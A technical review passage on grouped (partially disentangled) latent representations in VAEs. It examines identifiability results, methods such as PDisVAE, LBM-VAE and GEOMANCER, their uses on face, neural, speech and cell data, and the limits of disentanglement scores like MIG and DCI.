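Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, use information about which latent factors influence which observed variables. Suppose a lamp lights two fixed objects, and one set of sensors measures the left object and another the right. The lamp influences both sets, while each object's properties influence only one. They prove that a model with the sparsest pattern of influence separates the factors into three groups, one each for the lamp, the left object and the right object. This holds even if factors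 in different groups depend on each other, but factors within a group may remain mixed together.

This result assumes a smooth, invertible decoder and allows the overlap that strict mechanistic independence forbids. But a factor counts as influencing a variable if it does so for at least one combination of factor values. A ball that can move anywhere in an image therefore influences every pixel, so the pattern of influence cannot separate two such balls in the same scene. This makes the method better suited to measurements with fixed roles, such as sensor readings or columns in a table, than to images of moving objects.

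Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, considers piecewise affine decoders, which divide the space of codes into finitely many regions and apply a linear map plus a shift in each. Networks built from rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, have this form. Because the bent rotations in the examples above are not piecewise affine, adding one to such a decoder takes it outside the class Wu considers.

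The prior must be a mixture of Gaussians, and three further conditions apply:

- No affine change of the code, apart from leaving it alone, maps the mixture onto itself. In one dimension, equal amounts of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and 1 fail because they form a mirror image, but a mixture of 30% and 70% passes.
- Each region of the decoder has a boundary in the observed data where that region alone starts or stops contributing.
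- No two combinations of a region and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian in the data.

The data then determine the code up to a single affine map, which can still mix all the factors. If the dimensions are independent within every mixture component, only the order, scale and shift of the factors remain undetermined. A standard VAE does not meet the first condition, because its prior is a single isotropic Gaussian. The theorem also assumes as many observed variables as latent dimensions, but an image has thousands of pixels and only a few factors.

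Combining Wu's result with Theis's linear theorem gives conditions under which groups can be recovered without labels. With the decoder restricted as in Wu's result, the code is known up to an affine map, so finding the groups is a linear problem. If the true groups are independent, irreducible and non-Gaussian, and the model imposes the same structure, it must recover them up to their order and an invertible linear map within each group.

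## Whether the number and size of the groups can be found from data

ISA-VAE, HFVAE and PDisVAE require the user to divide the latent dimensions into groups before training. Someone with unlabelled data usually does not know the right division. PDisVAE uses groups of equal size, so 12 latent dimensions allow six choices of group number and size, from one group of 12 to 12 groups of one. If the sizes can differ, there are 77 choices.

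PDisVAE's training objective cannot be used to choose the number and size of the groups, because its penalty is always zero when all dimensions form one group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users may have no guidance on the groups. They suggest trying several settings, as they did with 4, 6 and 12 groups on recordings from a mouse's brain, and leave reducing group sizes automatically to future work.

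### Tests after training

Li and colleagues do offer a way to check groups once the model has been trained. They describe three things that a learned group of two dimensions can contain:

| Contents of the group | Test result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inseparable dimensions | Total correlation stays above zero under every linear map | The group is correct |
| One used and one unused dimension | One principal component is very small, or one direction looks Gaussian | The group is larger than necessary |
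| Two independent factors | Some linear map brings the total correlation to zero, and both dimensions are in use | The factors belong in separate groups |

The first test, the minimum total correlation over linear maps, has the same main limit as linear irreducibility, because a nonlinear map may still split the group. Estimates from a finite sample are also rarely exactly zero, so the user has to choose a threshold. In groups of three or more dimensions, a positive minimum shows only that the group does not split completely into single dimensions. For example, if a group contains the butterfly's two coordinates and an independent brightness, its total correlation never reaches zero, even though brightness belongs in its own group. Detecting this requires checking every possible split separately.

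Principal components can miss an unused dimension if they are computed from sampled codes. When the encoder ignores a dimension, it returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, so the samples have a variance of 1, much like those of a dimension in use. The means are all zero, so principal components computed from them reveal unused dimensions better. But a dimension that encodes a real factor imprecisely can still look unused. For example, if σ is 0.95 and the samples have a variance of 1, the means have a variance of only about 0.1.

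The normality test checks whether a direction has the Gaussian noise expected of an unused dimension. Li and colleagues accept a direction as noise if p > 0.05, but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear departure from a Gaussian. This can happen because the sample is small, or because the direction encodes a factor that is itself roughly Gaussian, as height is. Searching many directions for one that passes makes it more likely that a factor is mistaken for noise. In a very large dataset, the test can instead reject noise that is only slightly non-Gaussian.

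Li and colleagues tried the tests on 2,000 synthetic observations of three independent factors, using a PDisVAE with three groups of two dimensions. The total correlation within each group was very small, and each group had a direction that passed the normality test. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that each group contained one factor and one unused dimension. PDisVAE recovered the factors about as well as β-TCVAE.

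However, its objective does not favour this arrangement. A code with two factors in the first group, one in the second and none in the third has the same reconstruction, KL term and penalty. If the three factors were assigned at random to different dimensions among the six, each group would get exactly one factor 40% of the time. The number of groups was also correct from the start, so the experiment tests only whether users can recognise groups that are too large.

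Having too many groups is harder to detect. If an inseparable pair is split between two groups, each group can look normal on its own. The total correlation between the groups may stay above zero, which would be a warning, but a nonlinear encoder can remove it, for example by storing x and y/|x| for the butterfly.

### Clustering the output of ICA

For linear mixtures, researchers have long found groups by running ordinary ICA and then clustering the components that remain dependent. This works because the between-group total correlation equals the total correlation of all dimensions minus the total correlations within the groups. ICA minimizes the total correlation of all dimensions, and clustering then maximizes the sum of the within-group total correlations without changing the components.

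Optimising the two parts in turn is not guaranteed to give the best overall result, but Cardoso noticed that it often does. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that it does for certain groups, including those with spherically symmetric distributions and two-dimensional ones whose distribution is unchanged by a quarter turn. One example is a hue spread evenly around a circle. A quarter turn would move the simplified butterfly's wings into the empty space, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the method may still work there. An earlier version, *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, notes that ICA followed by sorting sometimes gave better results than algorithms designed for groups.

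Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, use this approach when the group sizes are unknown. After ICA, they estimate the mutual information between every pair of components, use these values as link strengths in a network, and divide the network into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. They tested it on 30,000 samples from ten groups with two to five dimensions each, 30 dimensions in all, and recovered the groups approximately. They also applied it to 4,800 computer-generated faces, compressed to 60 dimensions. For the faces, they set the number of groups to four and let the algorithm determine the sizes. The groups corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes.

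Links between pairs miss dependence that appears only among three or more components. In the exclusive-or example, every pair has zero mutual information, so the network has no links and the algorithm would leave three separate components. Póczos and colleagues warn that pairwise estimates can be insufficient, but report that these estimates work well in many practical cases. Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Beyond Independent Components*, choose the linear transformation and the clusters together. They look for components whose dependences form one or more trees, and each tree is a group.

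Clustering still requires a rule for when to stop merging. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) starts from the ICA components, merges them step by step and chooses the number of groups by minimum description length. This principle selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the data and the model's parameters.

The two coins that agree in 90% of tosses illustrate such a rule. Describing them jointly saves 0.53 bits per toss but needs one more parameter, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits to encode for n tosses. With 1,000 tosses, merging saves about 530 bits and adds 5. Merging would shorten the total description for any dependence above 0.005 bits per toss. With 200,000 tosses, that threshold falls to about 0.00004 bits, so the rule merges factors with weaker and weaker dependence as the dataset grows.

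The same method is difficult to apply to a VAE because a neural network can remove the dependence within an irreducible group. In the linear case, ICA cannot remove this dependence, so what remains shows which components belong together. For the butterfly, a VAE trained for full independence could store x and y/|x|, which would leave no dependence to use for clustering. The two mixed dimensions in the model that Träuble and colleagues examined raise the same problem. Clustering after ICA would be better justified for a model whose code is known up to an affine map, as under Wu's conditions.

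### A prior that learns the groups

Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) object in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* that the number and size of ISA-VAE's subspaces must be set in advance. Their model, LBM-VAE, learns during training which dimensions belong together, given only an upper limit on the number of groups.

It replaces the VAE's Gaussian prior with a latent block model, a statistical method for clustering the rows and columns of a table at the same time. In this table, each row is an image and each column a latent dimension. *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of Latent Block Model Estimators* (2017) sets out the central assumption: once the row and column clusters are known, all entries are independent, and the distribution of an entry depends only on its block, the combination of its row cluster and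 column cluster. LBM-VAE generates data in four steps:

1. Assign each image i to one of K image clusters, with probabilities π.
2. Assign each latent dimension j to one of L dimension clusters, with probabilities ρ.
3. If image i is in cluster k and dimension j is in cluster l, draw the value zᵢⱼ from a Gaussian with mean μₖₗ and variance σ²ₖₗ.
4. Decode each image from its row of values.

During training, the model estimates the probability r(i, k) that image i belongs to cluster k, and the probability c(j, l) that dimension j belongs to cluster l. The update for the dimensions is

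c(j, l) ∝ ρₗ exp( Σ r(i, k) E[log N(zᵢⱼ; μₖₗ, σ²ₖₗ)] )

where the sum runs over all images and image clusters. If the encoder returns mean m and standard deviation s for an entry, the expected value is −½ [ ln(2πσ²) + ((m − μ)² + s²)/σ² ].

Suppose an image has m = 2 in some dimension. For images of its kind, one dimension cluster predicts a mean of 2 and another a mean of 0, both with variance 1. The log-likelihood of this image is then 2 nats higher under the first cluster. For ten such images the difference is 20 nats, or odds of almost 500 million to one. In a large dataset, nearly every dimension therefore belongs to one particular cluster with near certainty.

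The update needs the encoder's output for every image, and that output changes at each training step. LBM-VAE avoids re-encoding the whole dataset by storing summary totals for each batch. After a training step, it subtracts the batch's old totals from the overall totals and adds the new ones. The model trains as an ordinary VAE for the first 30 of 200 epochs (passes through the data), before the block prior takes effect.

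The table shows average scores on Shapes3D over ten runs. HFS is the penalty for factorised support.

| Model | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.268 | 0.077 | 0.603 | 0.522 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.312 | 0.092 | 0.741 | 0.637 |
| β-VAE + HFS | 0.616 | 0.085 | 0.765 | 0.788 |
| β-TCVAE + HFS | 0.534 | 0.078 | 0.848 | 0.779 |
| LBM-VAE | 0.452 | 0.129 | 0.899 | 0.780 |

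LBM-VAE clearly improves on β-VAE and β-TCVAE without HFS. Its lead in DCI disentanglement over β-TCVAE with HFS is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.1. The baselines might also have done better with other settings, because each used only one. In the original HFS experiments, β-VAE with HFS reached a median of 0.912 on the same dataset. Essalih and colleagues attribute the lower MIG to the groups, since MIG is higher when a model concentrates each factor in one dimension.

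The comparison cannot show that learning the groups caused the improvement. The baselines had 10 latent dimensions, but LBM-VAE had 15 because the clustering becomes trivial when there are barely more dimensions than clusters. None of the baselines used groups or clustered the images. The scores also evaluate single dimensions, so they would be the same if the model had assigned those dimensions to different clusters.

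The best evidence about the groups is a plot of how images change as each dimension varies. One cluster controlled only the object's orientation, another only the wall's colour, and a third only the object's size. A fourth contained the unused dimensions. But a fifth controlled the object's colour, the object's shape and the floor's colour together. These three factors are independent in Shapes3D, so they should be in separate clusters if each group is irreducible.

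### What LBM-VAE's clusters measure

The rule for forming clusters makes the mixed cluster less surprising. Dimensions join the same cluster when their values have similar means and variances in each image cluster, whether or not they depend on each other. If the image clusters follow the shape of the object, which is unrelated to the colours of the wall and floor, the dimensions for the two colours can have the same mean and variance in every image cluster. The prior then gives no basis for separating them. A larger variance in one dimension could separate them, but the scale of a latent dimension is arbitrary because the decoder can undo it.

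The prior does not make the clusters independent either. Every image has one cluster label, which affects all of its dimensions. For example, take two equally common image clusters, with means of −2 and 2 in the first dimension cluster, −1 and 1 in the second, and a variance of 1 throughout:

| Pair of dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both in the first cluster | 0.80 |
| One in each cluster | 0.63 |
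| Both in the second cluster | 0.50 |

A dimension in the second cluster is therefore more strongly correlated with the dimensions in the first than with the others in its own. Essalih and colleagues mention the shared label as a limitation because different factors may divide the images differently. They plan to give each group its own image clusters. If the labels for different groups were independent, the groups would then also be independent under the prior.

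The upper limits on the number of clusters are another weakness. For Shapes3D, Essalih and colleagues allowed six dimension clusters because the dataset has six factors, and four image clusters because it has four object shapes. A user with unlabelled data would not know either number. The limit of six was also too low for the plotted model. One cluster held the unused dimensions, which left five for the six factors, so at least two factors had to share a cluster if all six were represented.

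Statisticians can estimate the numbers of row and column clusters in an ordinary table. For example, *Block clustering with collapsed latent block models* (2010) integrates out the block parameters, then samples both numbers together with the cluster memberships. Adding this method to a VAE would remove the need for fixed limits, but it would still estimate the number of clusters with similar distributions, which can differ from the number of independent groups.

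### Groups from effects or geometry

Matthes and colleagues define groups by their effects on the data, which gives a different way to count them. Two latent dimensions are linked if they change the same pixel. Under the conditions of Type D independence, the true factors are the connected parts of the resulting network. No choice of coordinates gives more parts than there are true factors, and a code that mixes dimensions from different factors gives fewer. One could therefore find the number and size of the groups by searching for the coordinates that give the most parts. Matthes and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, because they gave each model the correct number of groups.

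*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* uses the geometry of the data to find the number and size of the factors. An arrow that moves around a closed loop on a sphere, staying as parallel as possible to its previous direction, can end up pointing in a new direction. If the data form a product of several such curved spaces, an arrow that starts within one factor turns only within that factor. The paper's algorithm, GEOMANCER, estimates each factor's set of directions from neighbouring data points. A gap in a list of eigenvalues indicates the number of factors, and clustering the directions then gives each factor's dimension. The user supplies the total number of dimensions, the number of neighbours to use for each point and a threshold for the gap, but not the number or size of the factors.

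GEOMANCER correctly divided synthetic data with up to five factors. It was also tested on rendered images of a rabbit and a dragon, where the factors were the object's three-dimensional rotation and the direction of the light. Its average error was about 0.02 radians when it was given the true factor values. When it was given pixels or β-VAE codes, the error was between 1.15 and 1.30 radians, no better than chance (1.26). The method needs accurate distances between data points, which β-VAE codes do not preserve. It also does not suit flat factors such as position on a plane, where an arrow carried around any loop returns unchanged.

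Recent applications still set the number and size of the groups by hand. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the PDisVAE paper, divides 24 latent dimensions into four groups of six. It uses labels to assign one group to an object's rotation and another to its category. The two unlabeled groups both capture differences within categories, one mainly for faces and strawberries and the other mainly for cars and tables.

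## What grouped models have found in synthetic, face and brain data

The most direct test of a grouped model is whether it places each set of dependent factors in its own group when the true groups are known. The original experiments with ISA-VAE and HFVAE did not include this test, but those with PDisVAE did, using synthetic data. Researchers have also applied grouped models to faces, brain recordings, speech and cells, where the true groups are usually unknown.

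### ISA-VAE and HFVAE on independent factors

Stühmer and colleagues ran 1,280 experiments on three image collections: dSprites, Cars3D and 3D Faces (synthetic faces that vary in lighting and in horizontal and vertical angle). The table adds ISA-VAE to their earlier dSprites comparison, again using a representative model from the better half of the runs.

| β | β-TCVAE, MIG | ISA-VAE, MIG | β-TCVAE, reconstruction | ISA-VAE, reconstruction |
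|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −21.99 | −20.93 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.41 | −27.15 | −25.86 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −33.40 | −32.42 |

ISA-VAE has the higher MIG and the better reconstruction in every row. Its lead in MIG is largest at β = 2 and falls to only 0.01 at β = 3, where β-VAE scored 0.47. On 3D Faces, the version with learned exponents reached the highest MIG of all the models at β = 1, where the KL term has its ordinary weight. It also beat β-VAE on Cars3D at β = 1, but the advantage shrank as β increased.

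Li and colleagues object that ISA-VAE was never tested on data with grouped factors. They are right at least for dSprites, whose factors are all independent. The prior used on dSprites mainly fixes the orientation of the code, and a prior with the exponent 2.1 for every dimension would do that without any groups. Stühmer and colleagues compared ISA-VAE only with models that use a Gaussian prior, so their results cannot separate the effect of the groups from that of the prior's shape.

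Esmaeili and colleagues mostly used HFVAE with two groups, a discrete variable for an object's class, such as the digit in a handwritten image, and a set of continuous dimensions for style. This grouping gave no clear advantage on dSprites. Four models, including an ordinary VAE, scored 0.62 or 0.63 on FactorVAE's measure. On Eastwood and Williams's measure, HFVAE scored 0.39, β-VAE 0.41, the ordinary VAE 0.30 and β-TCVAE 0.29, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.16 over ten runs.

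When Esmaeili and colleagues changed the dimension for stroke thickness on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the digit stayed the same in HFVAE but sometimes turned into another digit in β-VAE. However, β-VAE also had no discrete variable, which could explain the difference without the grouping. The penalty between groups did help to separate class from style. With the weight within groups fixed at γ = 3, raising the weight β between groups increased the gap between how much information the discrete variable and the best continuous dimension held about the digit.

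Esmaeili and colleagues also tested HFVAE on combinations of factors missing from the training data:

1. Train HFVAE on all of MNIST, so that its dimensions can be used to measure properties such as thickness and width, for which MNIST has no labels.
2. Remove the images with a certain combination, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros.
3. Train again on the remaining images.
4. Encode and reconstruct the removed images.

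The retrained model reconstructed the removed digits, and histograms showed that it encoded their thickness and width correctly. But the only evidence is example images and histograms, with no score or comparison with an ungrouped model. The training data also still contained thin sevens and thick examples of other digits, so an ordinary VAE might pass the same test. The experiment therefore does not show that grouping was responsible.

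Esmaeili and colleagues called for datasets that would test more rigorously whether a model can describe correlations between factors with several dimensions.

### PDisVAE on synthetic groups

In the first experiment with PDisVAE, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 points from six latent dimensions, arranged in three independent groups of two, and combined the dimensions linearly into observations. PDisVAE recovered the groups when set to use three groups of two.

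This is a useful check that the penalty and its estimator work, but it is an easy case. The mixture is linear, so Theis's theorem already allows recovery of irreducible, non-Gaussian groups. The model also received the correct number and size of the groups.

The second experiment was the control with independent factors described earlier, which suggests that unnecessarily large groups need not do harm.

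The third experiment is more informative because it used images, which a linear decoder cannot generate accurately. Li and colleagues made a set of 805 images called partial dSprites, a small variant of dSprites for testing partial disentanglement. They compared the learned codes with the true factors:

| Score | β-TCVAE | PDisVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latent R² | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.49 |

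Latent R² is the share of the variation in the true factors that the learned code accounts for. PDisVAE leads substantially on both scores, so the grouped penalty helped even where no theorem guarantees recovery. But the code still left 46% of the variation unexplained. The dataset is also about 900 times smaller than dSprites, which makes its images easier for a network to memorise. As in the first experiment, the grouping suited the data, so the result supports PDisVAE for users who already know roughly which factors belong together. It is weaker evidence of how the method performs when they guess wrongly.

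### Group size in more than 100,000 models

Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) varied the group size on a much larger scale in *Disentangling Granularity*. Their model, β-STCVAE, is HFVAE with α = 1 and γ = 0, so it does not penalize dependence within groups.

A comparison of β-STCVAE and β-TCVAE covered more than 100,000 models trained on five image datasets, with 6 to 20 latent dimensions, five network sizes and β set to 2, 5 or 10. For each network size, the best group size was the one that gave the highest ELBO. It was large for small networks, smaller for medium-sized ones and large again for the biggest. With a suitable group size, β-STCVAE had a higher ELBO than β-TCVAE except in some settings on dSprites.

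Chen, Xiang and Wang attribute the V to the complexity of the features the models learn. In a small network, one dimension cannot hold a complete feature, so several must share it. A medium-sized network can fit a feature into one dimension. The largest networks learn features so complex that they again need several dimensions with a joint distribution.

The comparison with β-TCVAE has a simpler explanation that doesn't assume the data contain groups. β-TCVAE penalises dependence more heavily than the ELBO does, so it sacrifices some of the ELBO for independence. Larger groups exempt some of the dependence from this heavier penalty. The best group size also increased with β, as expected if groups help by reducing the effect of the penalty. An ordinary VAE maximises the ELBO directly, so with ideal training neither model could achieve a higher ELBO.

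β-STCVAE also had higher average disentanglement scores than HFVAE on four image datasets, over 100 runs of each model. Both used 16 dimensions in pairs, so the advantage may come from removing the penalty within groups. But β-STCVAE's scores also varied more between runs. With large groups and large networks, some dimensions carried no useful information at all. dSprites and Shapes3D, two of the four datasets, have independent factors, so good scores on them do not show that a model can find dependent groups.

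### Penalties that compare whole groups

An earlier study shows why the form of the penalty matters. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt FactorVAE and β-TCVAE to represent each factor with a vector of several dimensions instead of a single number.

The grouped version of FactorVAE shuffles whole vectors across the batch, so the discriminator can detect any dependence between groups. The grouped version of β-TCVAE uses an approximation that averages the total correlation among the first coordinates of all the vectors, among the second coordinates, and so on. This misses dependence between coordinates at different positions. If the first coordinate of one vector always equals the second coordinate of another, the penalty can be zero even though the two groups share information.

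On Shapes3D, the change raised the DCI score of FactorVAE from 0.44 to 0.55 but lowered that of β-TCVAE from 0.65 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the approximation, but there may be other causes, because on MPI3D the score fell for both models, from 0.21 to 0.16 for FactorVAE and from 0.27 to 0.11 for β-TCVAE.

The vectors made the factors easier to predict. Yang and colleagues trained each model on a tenth of the images, then trained simple classifiers on its codes using 500 labels. They tested the classifiers on combinations of factors absent from the model's training images. On Shapes3D, switching to vector codes raised accuracy from 39% to 96% for FactorVAE and from 47% to 98% for β-TCVAE. The vector codes also have several times as many dimensions, which could raise accuracy even if the grouping has no effect.

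### Faces and the mouse cortex

For the CelebA photographs, Li and colleagues divided 12 latent dimensions into 4, 6 or 12 groups. With 12 groups, PDisVAE is equivalent to β-TCVAE with an adjusted weight, so the comparison isolates the effect of grouping.

The clearest difference was in colour. When groups had several dimensions, one of them controlled the background colour and could vary it in more than one direction. When every dimension is its own group, each can change the colour only along a single line, for example from warm to cold.

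This shows that a group can correspond to something a person would name, but it is weak evidence that colour must be modelled as a group. A group is necessary only if the dimensions of colour depend on each other, and looking at generated images cannot show whether they do.

Li and colleagues also applied PDisVAE to imaging data from the cortex of a mouse, with the same three groupings. They interpreted the groups by inspecting the activity patterns each one represented, and concluded that the model found structure that full disentanglement would miss. Grouped models suit this kind of data because a brain region can have several related signals, as each heart does in the recordings of mother and fetus by De Lathauwer and colleagues. However, researchers can't check the groups in the cortex against separate physical sources, as they can with the two hearts.

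The reconstruction errors do not show which grouping fits best. The paper gives an error of about 0.47 in one place and errors of 0.049 and 0.059 in another. The tenfold difference is probably a misplaced decimal point or a change of scale, but it makes the groupings hard to compare. Even a clearly lower error would not confirm the groups, because reconstruction depends on how much information the whole code contains, not on how the model divides it.

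### Visual cortex in macaques

Wang and colleagues combined a grouped VAE with a diffusion model in MIG-Vis. (MIG here stands for mutual information guidance, not the MIG score.) They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques. The animals looked at 5,760 greyscale images of objects from eight categories, such as faces, cars and tables, at random positions, sizes and angles. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, while electrodes recorded activity on 58 channels in one animal and 110 in the other.

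The VAE compresses this neural activity, not the images, into the four groups of six dimensions described earlier. Labels supervise only the first group (rotation) and the second (category). The training objective adds a term for predicting these labels to the PDisVAE objective.

To find out what a group encodes, Wang and colleagues generate images that correspond to altered neural codes:

1. Train a network to score how well an image matches the values in a group. It learns to distinguish the code recorded for an image from codes recorded for other images.
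2. Choose an image and shift all six values in one group of its code by the same amount.
3. Add noise to the image in 135 of the diffusion model's 150 steps, which removes details but keeps some of the layout.
4. Remove the noise again, using the scoring network to steer the result towards an image that matches the shifted code.
5. Compare the new image with the original.

Shifting the first group rotated the object without changing its category. Shifting the second group could turn a face into a strawberry. Shifting the two groups without labels changed details within a category.

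The same shift could have different effects on different objects. In the first group, it turned faces clockwise and cars anticlockwise. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the codes lie on a surface shaped like a torus, with faces and cars on opposite sides. In the third group, changing the first two dimensions altered the direction of a face and its gaze, but the texture and lighting of a strawberry.

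That result for faces weakens the claim that the groups are separate, because the direction of a face is part of its pose, which the first group is supposed to encode. Another pair of dimensions in the third group also changed the viewpoint of faces. Either the groups share information about pose, or the diffusion model changes the pose of a face as a side effect of changing something else.

The findings also depend on how the groups are read out. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary decoder from neural codes to images, shifting the first group still produced some rotation, but shifting the second did not change the category. They attribute this to decoders averaging away subtle differences. The shifts are large, at 5 or 10 in each dimension. If the codes have a standard deviation of about 1, as a standard Gaussian prior encourages, these shifts go well beyond any recorded activity,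 so the scoring network has to extrapolate.

The numerical results do not show that the penalty between groups separated the features. The table gives the share of variance in the neural activity that each version of the VAE reconstructed:

| Model | First macaque | Second macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| Grouped VAE without labels | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| Grouped VAE without the extra penalty | 77.3% | 82.2% |
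| Full grouped VAE | 76.6% | 81.9% |

The labels and penalty together caused a loss of only about two percentage points. The full model also had a much higher MIG score than the ordinary VAE, at 44.2% against 33.3% for the first animal and 49.9% against 28.7% for the second. But unlike the ordinary VAE, it was trained on labels for rotation and category. Wang and colleagues give no MIG scores for the versions without labels or without the penalty, so the labels could account for the whole improvement.

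The extra penalty has a weight of 0.00005. If the other terms have the weights in the published objective, this raises the total weight on dependence between groups from 1 to 1.00005, which is too little to matter. The first two groups would then get their meaning almost entirely from the labels, and the model would be close to an ordinary VAE with labels for half of its dimensions.

In the first animal, the two labelled groups alone explained 32.5% of the variance in neural activity and the two unlabelled groups 20.9%, while all four together explained 76.1%. If the two sets were independent and their effects added up, the total would be 53.4%, so much of the activity seems to depend on combinations of labelled and unlabelled groups. The groups can still be independent, because independence concerns how often their values occur together, not how they combine to produce the data.

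### Speech and single cells

Other models use prior knowledge of the data to define their groups. DecVAE, introduced in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), splits a signal into frequency bands and gives each band its own latent subspace. The paper also tests whether these subspaces correspond to the factors that generated the data, which separating them does not guarantee.

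One test of DecVAE compares its subspaces with random groups of dimensions from the same code. Each subspace was more selective for particular factors than a random group with most ways of splitting the signal, but not with one that let frequencies mix between components. The same test would be useful for PDisVAE's groups in CelebA and the mouse cortex, because a person inspecting images can find a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary group.

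A second test retrained the model from different random seeds and compared the resulting subspaces. Versions of the same subspace across runs had a similarity of 0.28 to 0.77, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. Different subspaces within one model had a similarity of only 0.01 to 0.19. The subspaces were therefore fairly stable, which matters because random seeds strongly affect disentanglement in ordinary VAEs.

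However, a subspace can match a factor only to the extent that the factor has its own frequency band. A simple linear classifier could not identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from any subspace or from the whole code. Groups can therefore be stable and selective but still miss a property that matters to the user.

Biologists use groups to study how cells respond to a treatment. *Single-cell disentangled representations for perturbation modeling and treatment effect estimation* describes a VAE for gene expression, the activity of each gene in a cell. It has two groups of latent dimensions, one that the treatment can affect and one that it cannot. If a is the treatment and w the type of cell, the prior is

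p(z) = p(z₁ | a, w) p(z₂ | w)

The values in each part are Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend on the conditions shown. The model predicts how the same cell would have responded to another drug by changing the treatment while keeping the second group fixed.

The two groups are independent only among cells of the same type. If the means of both groups are high in immune cells and low in skin cells, the groups are correlated across all the cells. A penalty on the overall dependence between groups, like the one in PDisVAE, would push the model to remove this correlation and could discard information about cell type. Here the treatment labels determine what each group represents, so the model does not have to discover the groups from statistical dependence.

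## What grouping costs in scores, control and generalisation

Standard scores often penalise a model for storing one factor in several dimensions, even if it keeps that factor separate from all the others. This helps to explain why LBM-VAE had a high DCI disentanglement score but a lower MIG. Grouping also has a drawback for users, because a single dimension within a group may have no clear meaning.

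### A factor stored in two dimensions

Suppose a factor has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. One code stores both bits in a single dimension, while another stores one bit in each of two dimensions. In both codes, these dimensions record the factor completely and contain nothing else.

MIG depends on the gap between the two most informative dimensions, so the first code scores (2 − 0)/2 = 1 and the second scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. This penalty is deliberate. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* argues that if one dimension models a factor reliably, no other needs to contain information about it. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) accordingly describes MIG as a test of compactness.

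DCI disentanglement is 1 for both codes, because each dimension helps to predict only one factor. Completeness for a factor is 1 minus the entropy of the dimensions' contributions to predicting it, using the number of dimensions in the code as the base of the logarithm. If only two dimensions of a ten-dimensional code contribute, and they contribute equally, completeness is 1 − ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.70.

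| Code for the factor | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits in one of ten dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit in each of two dimensions, ten in total | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same, with ten more unused dimensions | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |

The last row has a higher completeness than the second, although the ten extra dimensions contain nothing.

*Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) shows a trained model with this problem, which stored floor colour, wall colour and object colour in two dimensions each. The model's MIG was only 0.13, but it scored 0.67 on FactorVAE's measure, which does not penalise splitting a factor across dimensions. However, some colour dimensions also affected shape or size.

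### Scoring whole groups

*Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of MIG for groups. Its model, GroupVAE, trains on pairs of images that share all the factors in one group, such as the object's properties, and penalises differences between the encoder's outputs for that group.

An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Weakly-Supervised Group Disentanglement Using Total Correlation* (2021), gives the clearer formula. If factor v belongs in group G, its score is

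[ max I(zᵢ; v) inside G − max I(zᵢ; v) outside G ] / H(v)

and group-MIG is the average over all factors. For the four-valued factor, the best dimension inside the group has 1 bit and the best outside has none, so the score is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. This is higher than the MIG of 0, but the formula still considers only one dimension at a time. Using the information in both dimensions together would give (2 − 0)/2 = 1.

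The GroupVAE paper takes the absolute value of the difference when computing group-MIG, which would reward a model for storing a factor in the wrong group. One of its example models, trained on Shapes3D, stored object colour mainly in the dimensions for background and viewing angle. Calculated from the published table of mutual information, this model's group-MIG is 0.33 without the absolute value and 0.57 with it. Tran and colleagues report 0.44, close to the 0.45 obtained by scoring the misplaced factor as zero.

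On Shapes3D, GroupVAE had a median group-MIG of 0.60, against 0.47 for the next best model. But its ordinary MIG was only 0.31, compared with 0.56 for AdaGVAE, which also trains on pairs but is designed to separate single factors. In GroupVAE's generated images, the object's size and type remained mixed within their group.

### Control inside a group

Group-wise independence allows that mixing because it does not determine the axes inside a group. Other parts of the model may favour certain axes, but those axes need not be meaningful to a person.

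Groups take more work to interpret than single dimensions. A row of ten images can show what one dimension does. With ten values per dimension, a group of two needs a grid of 100 images, and a group of three needs a cube of 1,000.

Adjusting one dimension at a time can also produce invalid codes. Suppose a group represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the current hue is at (1, 0). Raising the second coordinate to 1 gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and matches no hue. To move along the circle, the user has to change both coordinates together.

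One remedy is to rotate the axes after training, using principal component analysis or independent component analysis. Neither is guaranteed to find meaningful directions, and an irreducible group has no set of independent linear axes.

A few labels are more reliable if the factors are mixed linearly. Yang and colleagues showed this in their 2023 comparison of single numbers with vectors. They multiplied a code made of the true factor values by a random invertible matrix, which lowered its DCI score from 0.99 to 0.18. A linear regression trained on labels still recovered the factors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99.

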